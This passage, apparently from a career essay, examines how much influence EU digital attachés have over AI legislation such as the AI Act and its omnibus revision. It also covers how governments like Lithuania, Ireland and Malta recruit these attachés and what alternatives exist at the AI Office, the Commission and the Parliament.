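Bargaining success can also mislead, because a government may get what it wanted without having caused it. If the Commission has already proposed what Estonia wants, and most other states agree, Estonia will score well even if its attaché stays silent. Detailed case studies reduce this problem because they can show who changed position and when, but they can't show whether the same states would have moved if a different attaché had been negotiating.

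Heads of government can also take over a dispute from the attachés, as they did over foundation models in 2023 and as Chancellor Merz tried to do during the AI omnibus. National parties may also intervene. The day before a crucial omnibus trilogue, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament wrote directly to their European colleagues to oppose weaker rules, as The EU AI Act Newsletter reported. An individual attaché can't control such disputes, and couldn't have reopened the AI Act in early 2024, when, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted* (2024), the Belgian presidency gave governments a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice.

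Leaders intervene on only a few points, and usually late. The most capable AI models were one of those points, which is a problem for someone who wants the job because of them. Early influence is easier to get, but it may not last. Attachés had more say over these models in 2022, before ChatGPT made the subject political, but the negotiations of 2023 replaced much of what the working party had written.

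### Whose position the attaché defends

An attaché represents a government and may have to argue for weaker rules than they would personally choose. In November 2023, French, German and Italian negotiators had to defend codes of conduct for foundation models, whether or not they thought binding duties would be safer. An attaché who disagrees with a position can warn the ministry that it will isolate the country, suggest a different one, or look for a compromise the instructions allow. Once the government has decided, the attaché has to defend the decision or leave the file to someone else.

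The freedom that Chelotti found is limited in this way. Diplomats who have it mostly use it to interpret broad national guidelines, and if officials in the capital discover that an attaché is pursuing a private agenda, they can send stricter instructions. The work therefore suits people who can accept their government's general line on AI and want to improve how it is carried out. Someone with firm views on what the law should say may find the job frustrating, especially after an election changes the government.

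### Commission and Parliament staff

A Commission official who drafts a proposal acts before the attaché does. Two or three fairly junior people may write the first version of a law, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to it. In the data case this helped the like-minded group a great deal, since it only had to defend a text it already liked. But the drafter's superiors set the political aims, and colleagues can hold up the file, as the two rejections of the data proposal showed. Commission staff also have limited control over where they work and may spend years on an unrelated subject.

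An adviser to a member of the European Parliament writes amendments later, once the proposal is public. The adviser's influence depends on the member, especially on whether the member leads the Parliament's work on the file. If so, the adviser may negotiate much of the detail in the trilogue, where most missions have no seat. Advisers can also speak more openly than attachés, who could hardly discuss a live Council negotiation in a published interview under their own names. Kai Zenner, an assistant to the German member Axel Voss, gave an interview about the AI Act at a conference in Washington, which the lawyer Sickinghe published under Zenner's name in *AI Act in progress*.

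Unlike the other two, the attaché has a government's vote. The post also gives access to the other institutions, although missions differ in how well they use it. Governments can lobby the Commission before it publishes a proposal, as both sides did over data, and they can also lobby the Parliament. Perarnaud, drawing on earlier research, lists France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Czechia among the countries with the strongest links to the Parliament and the Commission. An attaché in one of these missions is more likely to influence a trilogue without attending it.

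### Why there is so little evidence

None of the 16 negotiations in the dataset concerned a law on AI, and all ended before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Perarnaud acknowledges that the data also leave out most of what governments do before a proposal appears and after a law is passed. Not every negotiator gave an interview. In the conversation with Meyer, Perarnaud said basic questions about who the negotiators are and what resources they have often go unanswered because of the "veil of secrecy" around the Council.

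The missions add to this secrecy to very different degrees. They have no specific duty to disclose anything. Civil Society Europe's *Analysis of the transparency of the Member States Permanent Representations* (2025), by a network of non-profit organisations, checked what all 27 published on their websites as of April 2025:

| What the mission publishes | Missions |
|---|---|
| A clear list of staff and their responsibilities | 22 |
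| Email addresses and phone numbers for all or most staff | 12 |
| A list of ambassadors' meetings with outside interests, updated in the past six months | 10 |
| All of the information checked, regularly updated | 6 |

The six were Croatia, Finland, Italy, Portugal, Romania and Sweden. Germany and the Netherlands disclosed only a few names and contact details. Ireland published neither contact details for its officials nor a list of meetings. Some missions told Civil Society Europe that they withheld names and portfolios to protect their staff's privacy.

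Even a perfect score would reveal little about attachés, because the meeting lists cover only the permanent representative and the deputy. A lobbyist can bring a finished amendment to the digital attaché without being listed.

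## How people get these posts

Each government chooses its own digital attachés, without EU involvement. It also decides how many officials to send to its Permanent Representation, which ministries they come from and how long they stay. Recruitment therefore differs by country. Many attachés are officials from the ministry that handles their subject at home, not career diplomats, and they hold diplomatic rank only while they are in Brussels.

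Lithuania, which takes over the Council presidency in January 2027, had 69 diplomatic posts at its Permanent Representation in 2024. The foreign ministry held 29 of them, and other ministries held nearly all the rest. These figures come from a staffing plan in the Lithuanian Ministry of Environment's *Dėl Vyriausybės nutarimo projekto*, a set of government papers from January 2025.

### Finding the right ministry

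A career diplomat joins the foreign ministry, usually through a national competition, and then moves between postings that may have nothing to do with technology. In Brussels, diplomats often do the coordinating work. *Representatives and Attachés*, published by Lithuania's Permanent Representation to the EU, lists them as Mertens aides, contacts for the Parliament and delegates on institutional affairs. Three of the institutional delegates cover the Antici Group on simplification, which handled the AI omnibus, so a generalist can end up with an AI file largely by chance.

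Subject attachés appear on the same list under their home ministries. The economy ministry has nine, and the transport and communications ministry has two for telecommunications and post. None has "digital" or "AI" in their title.

Ireland divides the work differently. *The Irish Presidency*, a guide by the political monitoring company DeHavilland, lists the mission's staff by home department. One first secretary from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment covers the Telecom working party and the Digital Omnibus, as well as copyright and online consumer protection. Three officials from the Department of Culture, Communications and Sport cover telecoms and post. Someone who chose a department based on the working party's name would therefore have joined the wrong one. Checking ministers' portfolios also helps, since Ireland's junior minister for AI is in the enterprise department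 too.

Neither list gives the officials' earlier jobs, so they can't show how long someone typically spends in a ministry before being sent to Brussels.

### What governments ask for

Lithuania's environment ministry drafted descriptions for three new attaché posts in January 2025. That spring, the Irish mission advertised for policy officers to support its attachés, in a notice carried by EU Bubble Jobs, *Permanent Representation of Ireland to the European Union is hiring a Presidency Policy Officer*. Malta's Ministry for Foreign and European Affairs advertised for a technical attaché on Schengen and asylum in summer 2026. None of these is a digital post, but the basic conditions for one are probably similar.

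| | Malta, technical attaché | Lithuania, environment attaché | Ireland, presidency policy officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and experience | Master's degree and one year of relevant work, or bachelor's and three years | Bachelor's degree and two years of work on EU matters | Degree in a relevant subject and two years of relevant work |
| Languages | Maltese and English; French an asset | English at C1, an advanced level | English; Irish and French an asset |
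| Other conditions | Maltese citizenship | Clearance for confidential documents | Permanent right to live and work in Belgium; police clearance |
| Length | Three years, the first on probation | 26 months | 18 months |

A person could meet these modest requirements in their mid-twenties, but they are only the minimum, and the notices don't show how strong the successful candidates were. In Malta a selection board marks each applicant out of 200, with a pass mark of 100, and gives credit for relevant experience. The person chosen must be able to move to Brussels within a month. The basic salary is about €34,800, and the ministry adds allowances for serving abroad.

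Malta's call is open to people outside the public service, which helps anyone who has worked on AI at a university or company. The board checks applicants' previous employers for conflicts of interest and reports any to a senior official, who is supposed to manage them. A past job at an AI company would therefore not automatically rule someone out.

The Maltese mission also has a more junior position, research analyst, whose holders can apply to become technical attachés after a year of satisfactory service. A traineeship is a more common first step into EU work in Brussels. Traineeships at the Commission and the Parliament usually last five months, and some missions take trainees too. Trainees can gain contacts and some knowledge of procedure, but a traineeship would not by itself meet the experience requirements in any of these three notices.

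### Recruitment for a presidency

A government needs far more people in Brussels when it chairs the Council. Lithuania planned to increase its diplomatic posts there from 69 in 2024 to 140 in 2027, and its total staff from 101 to 214. The economy ministry was to go from four posts to nine, which matches the current staff list, and the transport and communications ministry from three to seven. Lithuania chose to run its presidency mainly from Brussels, so it needed much of the extra staff at the mission.

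The whole government has to approve the creation of such a post. The minister responsible for the subject proposes it, and the foreign minister has to agree in writing. The economy ministry asked for five temporary attachés from 1 July 2025 to 31 August 2027, two months after the presidency ends. It put the cost at about €1.4 million, or roughly €127,000 a year for each post, which helps explain why governments don't keep teams of this size permanently.

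Ireland filled part of the gap with people from outside the civil service. Its mission offered policy officers 18-month contracts from September 2025 at €49,807 a year. Their tasks included preparing for, taking part in and reporting on working party meetings. Serving civil servants could not apply unless they were already on a career break. Applicants needed the right to work in Belgium and the ability to learn quickly about Irish politics and business, but the notice did not mention Irish citizenship. This suggests that the mission was prepared to hire foreigners. In 2013, two of the six people on Lithuania's environment team were consultants sent by the United Kingdom.

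*Presidency Policy Officer (Temporary)*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, also offered jobs in Dublin on contracts of six to 18 months, some of them to cover for staff who had moved to presidency work.

Temporary staff can't count on getting the subject they want. DeHavilland lists three policy officers on the Irish enterprise department's team, all working on competitiveness, and none is listed for the Digital Omnibus. Lithuania's economy ministry gave its five new attachés identical job descriptions, so candidates couldn't have told from them who would handle digital files. The environment ministry, by contrast, gave each of its three posts a list of subjects.

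Anyone interested in this route has to start early. Both Irish competitions closed on 4 April 2025, almost 15 months before the presidency began, and Lithuania's extra posts started 18 months before its own. If Greece, which takes over in July 2027, followed a similar timetable, it would already have recruited most of its team. Latvia takes over in July 2028, so its openings could appear in the first half of 2027.

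### Writing the instructions

Officials in the capital prepare the national position for each attaché, and someone who can't or doesn't want to move to Brussels can do that job instead. France Travail's *Adjoint au chef du bureau des finances et des politiques de l'Union européenne* (2025) advertised one such post at the French finance ministry in Paris. The deputy head of office follows EU funds for research, digital technology, transport and energy, and helps prepare and write France's instructions for the EU's budget procedure. The job covers funding for digital projects, but instructions on the AI Act would come from other offices.

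According to the Lithuanian job descriptions, attachés suggest to the "responsible specialists" at the ministry what position Lithuania should take in working parties and Coreper. Some of the foreign policy diplomats in Chelotti's survey said the capital adopted their suggestions, but a specialist who knows the subject well has less reason to do so. In a large state, where instructions tend to be more detailed, the ministry job may offer more say over the national position than the one in Brussels. The ministry job is also an obvious way to qualify for a posting, because it provides the experience with EU matters that Lithuania requires and makes the official known to the ministry that will choose the next attaché.

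### Timing and rotation

A posting of two or three years may not line up with the negotiations on an AI law. An attaché who began a three-year posting on the day the Commission proposed the AI Act would have left a month before ministers adopted it. Someone who began an 18-month posting in June 2024 would have spent nearly all of it between the Act's adoption and the proposal to revise it. The Irish policy officers who started in September 2025 were in Brussels for the whole of the AI omnibus, though few if any of them can have known it was coming when they applied.

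The prospects for 2027 look reasonable. Ireland aimed only for a progress report on the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposal to build up European computing capacity, so most of the negotiation will probably fall to Lithuania and Greece. Competitiveness ministers, rather than telecoms ministers, were due to discuss the new law on computer chips, so a different attaché may handle it.

Malta may dismiss an attaché for poor performance at any point. Options after a full term depend on the contract. Malta guarantees attachés from public bodies their old job back if their employer agreed to release them. A serving attaché there can also apply for another attaché post after two years. The Irish policy officers had no right to join the civil service afterwards. Lithuania's temporary attaché posts will end, and their holders will need another position by September 2027.

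Former attachés can take their knowledge of the Council to another institution. For example, in late 2025 the European Commission advertised for a seconded expert, an official on loan from a national administration, to join its AI directorate in Brussels for an initial two years. Such a secondment lets officials whose ministry currently has no AI file keep working on AI without resigning from the national civil service.

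### What the career guides advise

The guides written for people who want to work on AI policy say little about how to get these posts. For *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy*, JOMG_Monnet (2022) checked a list of options with four experts in the field and called the result tentative. JOMG_Monnet recommended working for member states, especially Sweden, which was about to take over the presidency, but did not explain how to get such a job. The dispute over foundation models peaked later in 2023, under Spain's presidency. JOMG_Monnet also expected work on a revision of the AI Act to produce results only after more than five years, but the Commission proposed a revision in less than three.

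*Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* is by an anonymous author who claims to have spent considerable time in the field and to have a strong network. Readers can't check these claims. The author advises people to work their way up in a national administration and points out that they can influence EU law from their own capital. Both points agree with the vacancy notices. The author also recommends "important" administrations, but most people can't choose which government to work for, because posts like Malta's are open only to the country's own citizens.

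The same guide suggests a master's degree from Sciences Po, the College of Europe, Oxford or Cambridge. Such a degree may well help with contacts, but none of the three notices specifies a university. Two years in a ministry's EU unit would do more to meet Lithuania's requirements.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, keeps a page of European resources but says it does "not yet have expertise on European policy careers". The page links to guides from 2019 and 2020 and lists a 2022 fellowship that combined training with a three-month placement. For the attaché's job, a current official at the mission or in the relevant ministry is likely to be a better source than these guides.

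### The AI Office and the Parliament

The 2024 guide's most urgent advice was to join the AI Office as soon as it opened, because it was going to hire about 100 people. That initial hiring is over. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and planned to add another 35 by the end of that year. It had hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024.

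Notices for national posts ask for experience with the EU or with the subject of the post, while the AI Office looks for a different kind of person. The first member of its safety unit, Jan Brauner, was a researcher at Oxford and the research institute RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. Someone with a technical background but no interest in government procedure would probably be happier at the AI Office. Its applicants must be EU citizens but can come from any member state, although there is some pressure to balance nationalities. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

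Someone who wants a permanent EU career can take the Commission's graduate competition. The Irish Times' *European Commission restarts graduate recruitment for first time since 2019* (2026) reported that the Commission did not open one between 2019 and February 2026. The 2026 competition, which closed on 10 March, was for generalists, so winning a place doesn't guarantee work on AI. But unlike an attaché on a fixed posting, a permanent official can wait for an AI post to come up.

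Assistants to members of the European Parliament go through the least formal hiring process. Candidates can write directly to a member who works on AI, so they have more control over their subject than most applicants to a ministry. JOMG_Monnet warned that it was hard to get such a post quickly without experience and some luck. The job is less secure than a civil servant's because the contract ends with the parliamentary term at the latest, and the next European election is in 2029.
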